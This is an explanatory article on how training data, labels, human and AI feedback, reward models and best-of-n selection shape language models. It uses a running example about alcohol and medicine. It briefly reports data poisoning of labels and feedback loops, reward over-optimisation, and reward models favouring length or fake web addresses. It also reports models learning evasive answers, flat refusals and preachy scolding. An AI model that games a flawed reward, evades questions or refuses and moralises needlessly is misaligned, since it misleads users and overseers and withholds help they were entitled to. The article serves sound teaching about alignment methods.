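# Data quality and feedback data in AI safety: how training data, labels and ratings shape a model and select its outputs

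## Where data, labels and feedback enter a language model

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). An algorithm adjusts the model's billions of numerical parameters until its predictions fit a very large set of examples. Further training then adjusts the parameters to favour some kinds of answer over others. The model's knowledge, manner and refusals depend on those examples and on the judgements that guide the later training. Developers who want a safe model therefore put much of their effort into data quality and feedback data. Data quality is how well the examples suit the developers' purpose. Feedback data consists of recorded judgements of what a model has written, such as a choice between two answers, a score, a thumbs up or down, or a written critique.

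Outsiders can see only part of this work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, lists limited and inconsistent transparency about training data as a gap in the evidence. The news outlet CNA reported in *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose the data and techniques behind their models. The fullest accounts come from projects that publish everything, such as *Olmo 3* (2025), by Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and its partner universities, and *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Closed laboratories may well differ in the details.

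### From raw text to a reply

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether she can drink alcohol while taking a certain medicine, and the right answer is no. The chatbot's reply depends on decisions that began long before she asked.

Developers first assemble the corpus, the body of text from which the model learns. They gather web pages, papers, books and code, then remove duplicates, spam and whatever else they judge unfit. The raw text on this user's question probably includes the manufacturer's leaflet, some pharmacology papers, and forum posts by people who had a few beers with their tablets and felt fine. No team can read a corpus this large, so people write the rules and leave the sorting to classifiers, programs that assign each document to a category.

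In the Olmo 3 corpus, for example, people and language models divided the work of filtering academic PDFs. Human annotators helped establish which types of document were not meant for the public and which personal details to treat as sensitive. One language model then looked for such details on the first page of each document, a smaller one identified the document's type from its first 5,000 characters, and a set of rules combined the results. This step removed 4.9% of the documents that reached it. Together with the other steps, which dealt with language, spam, failed text extraction, near-duplicates and odd formatting, it reduced the collection from 238 million PDFs to 108 million. Some developers also remove text on dangerous subjects, such as weapons, at this stage.

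After cleaning the data, developers still have to decide how much of each kind of text to use. Ettinger and colleagues decided this largely by experiment. They trained many tiny models on different mixtures, tested each one, fitted a regression that predicts test results from the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. The proportions therefore depend on which tests people choose. If no test covers drug interactions, nothing in the calculation prevents text about them from being cut.

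Pretraining comes next and is the largest stage. Together with two shorter stages on more selected text, it took about 47 of the 56 days spent training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model. The model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens, up to 5.9 trillion for Olmo 3 and 15.1 trillion for the largest K2-Horizon model. This needs no human labels, because the right answer to each prediction is the token that comes next in the text. It also gives the model no explicit signal that the leaflet deserves more trust than the forum post. Developers can favor some kinds of text by changing how often each kind appears. In one example from *Olmo 3*, the 40% of pages with the lowest quality scores are removed and the best 5% appear seven times. Developers can also create text. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon pretraining data are synthetic, meaning that programs or other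 models generated them. When a model generates training text, the quality of its output affects the quality of the next model's data.

The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, even if that text is a question. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that base models handle instructions the same way, as text to complete. Given the question about alcohol, such a model might produce three more questions in the style of a health forum.

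Fine-tuning on demonstrations corrects this. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and a demonstration pairs a prompt with a response worth imitating. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), humans or existing models write the ideal responses that the company uses. A label is a judgement attached to an example, such as "harmful" or "correct". A demonstration carries an implicit label, because somebody decided that it belonged in the set. Label noise is the share of labels that are wrong or that another competent labeller would dispute. A demonstration that assures the user that one glass of wine does no harm would be a damaging example of such noise, because the training presents it as a response to imitate.

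Good demonstrations take time and money to produce, and for qualities such as tone or tact there is often no single correct response to write down. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one. A comparison records which of two answers to the same prompt a judge preferred. The paper's running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check. The judge preferred the second answer, but the comparison does not record whether this was because of the name, the caution or the fuller wording.

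Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which scores any answer. They then adjust the policy, the model that writes the answers, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some methods leave out the reward model and adjust the policy directly from the comparisons. Either way, developers choose whom to ask and what to ask them. Liu and colleagues describe the resulting feedback as noisy, subjective and different from one annotator to the next.

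Developers now use automatic checks as well as human judgments at this stage. The K2-Horizon team trained separate versions of its largest model on search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. A verifier scored the outcomes of each version's actions, and training favoured the successful ones. For two smaller models, the team also built preference pairs from the models' own repetitive loops. Automatic checking suits work with a testable result, such as mathematics or code. Advice about a medicine is harder to check because no program can run the answer to test it. Developers who want several qualities in a model must also weigh them against each other. OpenAI considers, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its written specification and liked by users, and it notes that the relative weights shape the finished model's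 behaviour.

Selection continues after training. A developer can have the policy draft several answers and return only the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-n selection. An output filter is a classifier that blocks answers it rates as harmful or faulty before the user sees them. People decide how strict to make the filter, and one that is too strict could block a correct warning about alcohol because the warning mentions overdose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers often gather users' reactions to the answers that get through and use them for further improvements, so feedback on one version can become training data for the next.

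### Two senses of AI security

"AI security" can mean protecting a model from people who deliberately attack it or, more broadly, also protecting against the model's own harmful behaviour. English-speaking researchers often call protection against harmful behaviour "safety" and use "security" only for attacks. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both, so translations of Chinese official standards tend to use "security" where an English writer might have used "safety".

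In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish the two by intent. They define AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as a system's resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. Under these definitions, it is a safety failure if a model gives false medical advice because its training data were too limited, and a security breach if an attacker poisons the training data. Usage remains unsettled, though, and Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* counted malicious use under safety.

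Bad training data can have the same effect whether or not anyone intended harm. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* describes an insider who labels images for an abuse detector and mislabels some of them, by accident or on purpose. Either way, the detector learns the same errors. Planting training examples or ratings to change a model's behaviour is called data poisoning. Google warns that people could also do this through the user feedback loop, by maliciously encouraging incorrect answers.

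Accidental errors and deliberate attacks need different defences. Lin and colleagues draw an analogy with networking, where a checksum, a short number computed from a message, reveals accidental corruption, but an adversary can alter the message and recompute the checksum to match. Similarly, a second and third rater will catch many honest labelling mistakes, since independent mistakes seldom coincide, but they help much less against an attacker who controls several rating accounts. In that case, knowing who supplied each label and what happened to it afterwards becomes more useful.

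### What "data quality" can mean

Google's primer tells developers to ask whether their data are high-quality, complete, accurate and relevant. "High-quality" can refer to at least six properties, and a dataset can have some of them without the others.

Data are accurate when the text is true and the labels are right. Labels can be accurate without being precise. "Unacceptable" may be an accurate label for a reply that recommends wine with the tablets, but "false claim about a drug interaction" gives a developer or a classifier far more information. Coverage means that the data include rare cases as well as common ones, such as patients with liver disease among people who ask about alcohol. Averages can hide losses in particular areas. When Ettinger and colleagues optimised the mixture of topics in their web text, small test models improved on average across 54 tasks but got slightly worse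 on 13 of them. Crude cleaning rules can also reduce coverage. The same team dropped PDFs that were more than 30% tables or contained more than 20% numbers. This was presumably a sensible way to remove junk, but a rule like that could also discard a useful table of drug interactions.

Consistency means that different labellers give the same example the same label. Known origin means that developers can say where an example came from and how they changed it. Google uses "lineage" for the record of datasets and their transformations, and uses "provenance" more broadly, to include the computing infrastructure and cryptographic signatures that reveal tampering. The last property is the absence of harmful content, which ranges from abuse and private information to instructions for making weapons.

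These aims can conflict, as the Olmo 3 team found with personal information. A conference paper gives its authors' names and employers, and a bank statement may give the same facts about its owner. If developers delete every document that links a name to an employer, they protect the bank's customer but lose a large part of the scientific literature, including much of the accurate text on medicines. The model may memorise somebody's finances if they keep everything. The team's rule was to ask whether a document of that type is intended for public dissemination. This seems reasonable, but privacy then depends on how well a classifier recognises a bank statement.

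### Four answers and three raters

To illustrate consistency between labellers, suppose the policy drafts four answers to the question about alcohol. The first is correct and clear. It tells the user not to drink, explains why and says how long to wait after the last dose. The second is a curt "No." The third says very confidently that a drink or two is fine, which is wrong. The fourth compliments the user on a thoughtful question and remarks that every body is different, but never says whether she can drink. Three raters mark each answer as acceptable or unacceptable.

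| Answer | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
| Correct but curt | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
| Confident and wrong | unacceptable | unacceptable | unacceptable |
| Flattering and evasive | unacceptable | unacceptable | acceptable |

The raters disagree only on the evasive answer, which Rater 3 passed because it contains nothing false. Rater 3 may not have been careless, since the instructions may not have specified whether a reply that avoids the question counts as a failure. The labels also don't distinguish the clear answer from the curt one. Comparing the answers in pairs would distinguish them, and four answers make six pairs.

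Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same label. Three raters form three pairs, so four answers give twelve chances to agree. The raters agree in ten of them, or 83%. (A stricter count, of answers on which all three concur, gives three out of four, or 75%.)

Some of that agreement would have arisen by luck. Seven of the twelve labels in the table are "acceptable" and five are "unacceptable". Two raters who handed out labels in those proportions without reading anything would both say "acceptable" with probability (7/12)² and both say "unacceptable" with probability (5/12)², which adds up to about 51%. A fairer measure asks how much of the possible improvement over luck the raters achieved:

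(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.83 − 0.51) ÷ (1 − 0.51) here, or about 0.65. Statisticians call this kind of measure kappa. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The correction matters most when one label is very common, as it usually is when people screen ordinary conversations for harm. If two raters each mark 95% of 1,000 answers harmless, again without reading them, they will agree on about 905, because 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. But they will both flag only two or three of the same answers as harmful, while about 95 others will be flagged by just one rater. So 90% agreement on these labels would not be evidence that the raters can recognise harm. Even 95% raw agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.47 here, compared with 0.90 if harmful and harmless answers were equally common.

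A high kappa also doesn't guarantee that the labels are true. If none of the three raters had known anything about the medicine, they might all have accepted the confident but wrong answer, and they would have agreed perfectly on it.

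## Learning a reward from human comparisons, 2017 to 2022

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries things out, gets a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to get more of it. The method's big early successes with neural networks came in games and similar settings, where a programmer could write down exactly what earns the reward. Many tasks don't allow this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer could write a simple formula based on the robot's sensor readings, but the robot might then score highly without doing what anybody wanted. People could demonstrate the task instead, but movements are hard to demonstrate for a body that has many joints and looks nothing like a human one. Rating everything the agent does would take too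 long, since such agents practise for hundreds or thousands of hours.

The researchers, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, collected a fairly small number of human judgements, covering less than 1% of what the agent did, and trained a second network to predict them. For each judgement, a person watched two one- or two-second clips of the agent and picked the better one, called a tie, or declined to compare them. The agent learned to behave in ways the second network predicted people would prefer, and the person then compared clips of its new behaviour.

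Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because they found that people compared clips more consistently than they scored them. For simulated robots, training a model to predict comparisons also worked much better than training it to predict scores, but for Atari games neither was consistently better.

Most of the judges were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of each task. With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari games needed 5,500 comparisons each, and the results varied. The agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, but in the racing game Enduro it beat an agent trained on the real score, because the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking. The researchers themselves then taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which it is unclear how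 anyone would write a reward formula. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their time.

They also found that people had to keep giving judgements throughout training. When they collected comparisons only at the start, the agent reached situations that the reward network had not been trained to evaluate. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

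### From backflips to chatbots

Language models had a similar problem because developers trained them to imitate human text, which penalises an invented fact and an unusual synonym in much the same way. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) instead used human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. In earlier work at OpenAI, labellers had liked summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor, so this team paid its labellers by the hour, explained its own choices on practice examples, answered questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Before comparing two summaries, labellers wrote down what they thought each one meant without having seen the post, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post would have missed.

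The team collected 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to those written by the posts' authors 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only by imitation, the figure was 43%. Part of the improvement came from length, since the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback, length explained about a third of the advantage over imitation. After correcting for length, people still preferred that model's summaries to the authors' summaries about 65% of the time.

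Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, moved from one task to almost anything that OpenAI's customers might type, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test that checked, among other things, whether they could spot harmful answers. The contractors wrote demonstrations and, for some 33,000 prompts, ranked between four and nine answers. Ranking is an efficient way to gather comparisons, since nine answers make 36 pairs, but pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. When the team shuffled the pairs as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, learning the peculiarities of its training examples, so the team kept the pairs from each ranking together.

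Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it was made from, 85% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should only use information in the prompt, the InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but did not do significantly better on two tests of social bias. During training, the team put helpfulness first, even when a request might be harmful. They told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

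Anthropic collected separate data on helpfulness and harm for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In a second task, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into harmful replies and chose the *more harmful* one. The dataset contained about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. At one point, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. For around five weeks, the team also retrained its models roughly weekly and gave the new ones to the crowdworkers, so that the comparisons would cover better replies. Crowdworkers preferred the final model's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, although the researchers warn against reading much into this.

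In the second task, crowdworkers steered each conversation towards the worst reply, so the data showed what to avoid but seldom what a good reply to a harmful request would look like. A flat refusal scored well and was easy to learn. Some early models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

### How often the labellers agreed

The last column corrects for chance as before. Chance agreement is 50%, because two people guessing between two answers will agree half the time.

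| Study | Who agreed with whom | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | labellers with researchers | 77% | 0.54 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | researchers with each other | 73% | 0.46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | labellers who produced training data, with each other | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | a separate group of labellers, with each other | 77.3% | 0.55 |
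| Bai and colleagues | crowdworkers with researchers | about 63% | 0.26 |

These numbers are modest and not strictly comparable, because some pairs of answers are harder to judge than others. In the summary project, agreement ranged from about 65% to 85% depending on the labeller and the pair. Researchers who discussed their comparisons reached about 95%, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from unclear criteria or careless reading rather than deep differences in taste. Taking the majority of three labels also raised labellers' agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected one label per comparison to cover more comparisons.

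Anthropic had selected its crowdworkers for how well they wrote, not for agreement, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges. Their 63% agreement with the researchers gives that theory little support. Yet the largest reward model trained on their choices agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, probably because individual slips partly cancel out over many thousands of comparisons. Mistakes that crowdworkers share don't cancel out. For example, they often preferred replies with web addresses that did not work, and a reward model cannot learn from such choices that the addresses were fake.

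### From choices to scores

All four projects turned choices into scores with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer gets a score r, and the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. Chess ratings work similarly. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

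Suppose the reward model scores the clear answer about alcohol at 1.2 and the curt "No." at 0. The gap is 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77, so the model predicts that 77% of judgements will favour the clear answer. If the confident but wrong answer scores −2, the model predicts that the curt answer will beat it 88% of the time and the clear answer will beat it 96% of the time. The model can make such predictions even for pairs that nobody has compared.

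Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, it tries to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is −log 0.77, or about 0.26, if the judge chose the clear answer, and −log 0.23, or about 1.46, if the judge chose the curt one. The surprising choice also changes the scores more, because each vote moves the gap between them with a force equal to the probability that the model gave to the other outcome. A vote for the clear answer widens the gap with a force of 0.23, and a vote for the curt one narrows it with a force of 0.77. These forces balance when 77% of the votes go to the clear answer, so the gap settles where the predicted share matches the actual share if the model has enough data and capacity.

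The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. As Liu and colleagues put it, comparisons identify only differences in reward. Developers therefore have to choose a zero point, and both OpenAI teams shifted the scores so that human-written examples averaged zero. The comparisons also don't determine how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another, so a 3 for an answer about medicine and a 2 for an answer about chess do not show that the first answer is better.

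The formula also implies that judges almost never make mistakes when the gap is large, but tired people sometimes do. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of judgements were random. This lowers the prediction for the clear answer from 77% to 74% and caps every prediction at 95%. The assumption accounts for random mistakes but not for a bias that many judges share. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, warns that inference may suffer when judges have unknown systematic biases.

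### Training against the score

Once the reward model exists, developers train the policy to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, usually the one fine-tuned on demonstrations. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, in units called nats. Here it is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the natural logarithm of how many times as likely each answer is now as it was under the starting model. An answer that has become eight times as likely contributes log 8, or about 2.1 nats, to that average. The coefficient β is the penalty per nat.

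Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from writing the same kind of answer every time, and it keeps the answers similar to the ones the reward model was trained on. The second reason matters because reward models make mistakes. Theirs was biased towards longer summaries. When an editor had improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

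The smaller β is, the more such a mistake changes the model's behaviour. Suppose the starting model gives the clear answer about alcohol 20% of the time and a long-winded version of it 1% of the time, and the reward model wrongly scores the long-winded one 0.3 higher. If training reached the exact optimum of the objective, it would multiply each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. With β at 1, the long-winded answer would be about 7% as common as the clear one. With β at 0.05, it would be about 20 times as common.

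With a very large β, on the other hand, training barely changes the model. At a β of 10, the reward gap of 1.2 between the clear and the curt answer would raise the odds of the clear one by only 13%, even though the developers had paid for thousands of comparisons.

Real training generally stops well short of the optimum, so small penalty coefficients are less dangerous than this suggests. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 for their main models. When they varied the coefficient, light optimisation improved the summaries, but with further optimisation people liked them less and less while the predicted scores stayed high, a failure called over-optimisation. Bai and colleagues used only 0.001. Their policies usually moved less than 100 nats from the starting model, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward, and they suspected it was unnecessary.

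The penalty doesn't preserve all of the starting model's abilities. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT got worse on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. They greatly reduced these declines by adding a third term that rewarded the policy for still predicting ordinary pretraining text well.

### What one number leaves out

A single score can't represent two groups with opposite tastes. If half of all users want the curt "No." and the other half want the explanation, the votes split evenly and the two answers get the same score, as they would if nobody had a preference. The InstructGPT team looked for such differences by dividing its labellers into five groups, training reward models on four of them and testing on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of the held-out labellers with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they were trained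 on. All the labellers had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions, so we can learn little from this small drop about how well the scores would suit everyone else. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves. The labellers also had to guess what the prompt writers wanted, because they had not written the prompts themselves.

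The score is also a poor measure of how much a choice matters. If 95% of judges prefer one reply to another, the gap is about 2.9, whether they chose a correct warning over a dangerous mistake or a reply without a typing error over the same reply with one. Anthropic asked crowdworkers how strongly they preferred a reply, but used their answers only to discard the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally. The team saw no good reason beyond simplicity and precedent to use the resulting score directly as the reward, and thought that punishing bad behaviour more heavily might improve the model's worst answers.

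A comparison also doesn't record the judge's reasons, as with the one about South Africa's president. One of Anthropic's test questions was how US presidential elections work. The reward model scored a detailed answer much higher than an honest "I don't know", even though the answer contained several errors that a judge could have pointed out in a sentence.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes a way to use such explanations. A person writes a comment on an answer, and a language model drafts several revisions based on it. A scoring function picks the revision that best uses the comment, and developers fine-tune a model on the chosen revisions. Success depended heavily on the model's size. In a simple test of removing offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model succeeded 38.5% of the time and the two smallest about 1% of the time.

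The loss can be exaggerated, though. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer-reviewed, analysed a dataset with choices, scores and written comments on the same answers. Choices alone carried most of the information needed to recover the annotators' overall preference, and the scores and comments added little. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the target was itself a preference. The comments were more useful for explaining why annotators disagreed or why a score was high or low.

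### Feedback written by a model

Human comparisons are slow to collect, and they go out of date when developers change their minds about what they want. For example, crowdworkers had rewarded Anthropic's models for evasion, and correcting this with human labels would have meant collecting new ones. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human labels for harmlessness with labels from a language model that followed written principles. This was the first large substitute for human judgement in this kind of training.

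The method has two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to elicit a harmful answer. For example, when asked how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app. The researchers then instruct the model to criticise its answer using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and to rewrite the answer accordingly. In the new version, the model says that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and advises against it. The model does this four times for each prompt, and the researchers fine-tune a fresh pretrained model on the revisions. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful anyway. Large models did about as well when told to revise without criticising first.

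In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model selected the better one according to a randomly chosen principle, such as which answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The researchers combined the resulting 182,831 harmlessness comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture and continued as before. People still supplied all the helpfulness labels, the principles and some worked examples.

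The AI labels kept the labeller's degree of confidence, which the human labels had lost. If the labelling model gave the first answer a 70% chance of being better, the researchers trained on the 70% rather than recording a plain win, and this worked much better. But when they had the model reason step by step before choosing, its probabilities almost always came out close to 0% or 100%. They got the best results by forcing those probabilities into the range from 40% to 60%, which limited the gap that any single label could teach between the two answers' reward scores to about 0.4.

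Crowdworkers judged the new models less harmful than models trained on human harmlessness labels, at a given level of helpfulness. The new models were also almost never evasive. However, the test instructions somewhat favored the new models. The researchers told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were equally harmless, whereas the older human labels came from a time when evasion was acceptable. Some of the advantage probably reflects this new definition of a good answer rather than the switch from human to AI feedback. It also shows the method's practical appeal, since developers can change a written principle quickly.

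Bai and colleagues also found that too much training made the models preachy. Some scolded users or told them they were "valid, valued, and cared for", regardless of what the users had asked. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. The researchers had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way and thought a wider group should develop them in future.

### What the pipeline had become by 2026

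According to *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, most large-scale training still relies mainly on comparisons between two answers. But a learned reward is now one of several training signals, and developers can choose the one that suits the task.

Automatic checks, like those used for K2-Horizon, have become more important as models have started to act as agents that search, run programs and use other tools, because software can check many of an agent's steps individually. A single comparison of two finished answers would show little about which step in a long task went wrong.

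Written rubrics help with some of the cases in between. A rubric lists the qualities that a good answer should have, and a judge rates each one separately. For the question about alcohol, the items might be whether the answer tells the user not to drink, whether it says how long to wait after the last dose, and whether everything in it is true. The flattering, evasive answer would fail the first two items, and Rater 3 would no longer have to guess whether dodging the question counts as a failure. According to the survey, detailed guidelines of this kind make annotators more consistent. Somebody still has to decide what goes into the rubric and how many points to deduct for a missing waiting time compared with a false statement.

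## Picking the best of several outputs and blocking the worst, since 2020

A developer can use a reward model to choose among a policy's answers without training the policy on the scores. In this method, called best-of-n selection, the policy writes n answers to the same prompt independently, with enough randomness that they differ. The reward model scores each answer, and the developer's software returns the one with the highest score.

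If the reward model scores the four draft answers about alcohol and medicine at 1.2 for the clear one, 0 for the curt one, −0.5 for the evasive one and −2 for the wrong one, the user sees only the clear answer. Without selection, she would have received whichever answer the policy wrote first.

Stiennon and colleagues used this method in 2020 as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning. They generated between 8 and 512 summaries of a Reddit post and kept the one with the highest score. This needed no further training, whereas reinforcement learning on their 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day).

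A year later, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, compared selecting the best of several answers with reinforcement learning. They trained versions of GPT-3 to search the web through a text browser, collect quotations and write referenced answers to questions from a Reddit forum. When a reward model picked the best of 64 answers from the largest model, people preferred that answer to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. After reinforcement learning against the same reward model, people preferred the new model's answers to the original's only 58% of the time. The researchers suggest that selection may have done better partly because it used more computation, and because the web is unpredictable and a model with 64 attempts can visit many more sites before the reward model judges what it found. Combining the two methods brought no significant benefit over selection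 alone.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, applied selection to school mathematics. They collected 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps to solve, and trained a verifier, a model that estimates the probability that a solution is correct. For training data, a fine-tuned GPT-3 model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and each solution was labelled automatically by whether it reached the known final answer. For a new problem, the model again wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked one. This improved results about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. It did not help when there were few training problems. The researchers attributed this to the verifier learning particular answers before it learned to recognise correct reasoning.

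They also stopped training the solution-writing model after two passes through the data. With longer training, its single best guess kept improving, but its 100 guesses became too similar for choosing among them to help much.

### What selection achieves with a perfect score

Assume for now that every answer is either good or bad, and that the score always ranks good answers above bad ones. If each draft is good with probability p, all n drafts are bad with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of having at least one good answer to return is therefore

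1 − (1 − p)^n

If the policy gives a good answer 20% of the time, four drafts have a 59% chance of including one, and sixteen drafts have a 97% chance. Each extra draft adds less than the one before, because it only helps when all the earlier drafts were bad. Selection also does little for a question the policy almost never gets right. If the policy gives a good answer 0.1% of the time, sixteen drafts have less than a 2% chance of including one.

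Quality usually comes in degrees, so it's also useful to know how often the selected answer would beat a single fresh one. Put the fresh answer together with the n drafts. All n + 1 answers come from the same policy, so each is equally likely to be the best of them. The fresh one comes top with probability 1/(n + 1), and the selected answer beats it with probability

n ÷ (n + 1)

The remaining quantity is how far selection moves the outputs away from the original policy, measured by KL divergence. Give every possible answer a position u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the policy's answers that score below it. A single draft is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. The best of n drafts lands at u with density n·u^(n−1), so answers at the very top become n times as likely as before, and answers near the bottom almost disappear. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that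 ratio over the selected answers, which is log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). For the best of n drafts, log u averages −1/n. This gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

| Drafts (n) | At least one good answer, if p = 20% | Beats one fresh answer | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 59% | 80% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 97% | 94% | 1.84 |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 98% | 3.17 |

The KL formula is only an upper limit, though researchers used it for years as if it were exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, and showed that n/(n + 1) is also an upper limit. The derivation above assumes that the drafts never repeat. Their counterexample is a model that can give only two answers, one better than the other, with equal probability. The best of n is the worse answer only if all n drafts are, which happens with probability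 1/2^n. At n = 4 the true divergence is about 0.46 nats. It can never exceed log 2, or about 0.69, because the better answer can only go from 50% to 100%, but the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is close to the true divergence for long answers that the policy seldom writes twice, and too high for questions that nearly always get the same answer.

Even at its upper limit, best-of-n changes a model's outputs much less than reinforcement learning can. The best of 512 summaries is at most 5.2 nats from the starting model, while the final models that Stiennon and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning had moved 14 and 18 nats. Best-of-n can also select only from the n drafts, so it can make any kind of answer at most n times as likely. If one answer in a million contains terrible advice, at most four in a million will at n = 4, even if the reward model gives that advice the highest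 score.

All of this assumes a perfect score, and real scores are far from perfect. With 64 drafts, a perfect score would pick an answer that beats a fresh one about 98% of the time, but people preferred the selected WebGPT answers only 68% of the time. Some of that gap would remain with any score, because people disagree about close cases. The rest presumably comes from the reward model's mistakes, and choosing from more drafts with a flawed score can make outputs worse.

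Under *Soft Best-of-n*, the software picks one of the n answers at random, with probability proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's score, instead of always returning the top one. If the choice is between the clear answer (1.2) and the curt one (0), it returns the clear one 77% of the time with λ at 1 and almost always with λ at 0.1. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) contains a proof that, as n grows, the outputs approach the exact optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, with λ in the role of the penalty coefficient β. The remaining divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A developer can therefore get the effect of a chosen penalty without training anything, but has to generate more drafts.

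### Ways of judging the drafts

In one problem that Cobbe and colleagues collected, a woman bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. Each person gets six, because 4 × 24 = 96 and 96 ÷ 16 = 6. But a solution that wrongly adds the four and the two also gives six.

When a verifier is trained on final answers, both solutions are labelled "correct". *V-STaR* (2024) calls this kind of verifier an outcome-supervised reward model. Its labels are easy to produce, since a program can compare two numbers, but Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that some of them reward bad reasoning. They also found that a small verifier paired with a large solution-writing model worked much better than a large verifier paired with a small solution-writing model. They took this as a hint that verifiers often rely on coarse signs of correctness instead of checking the work.

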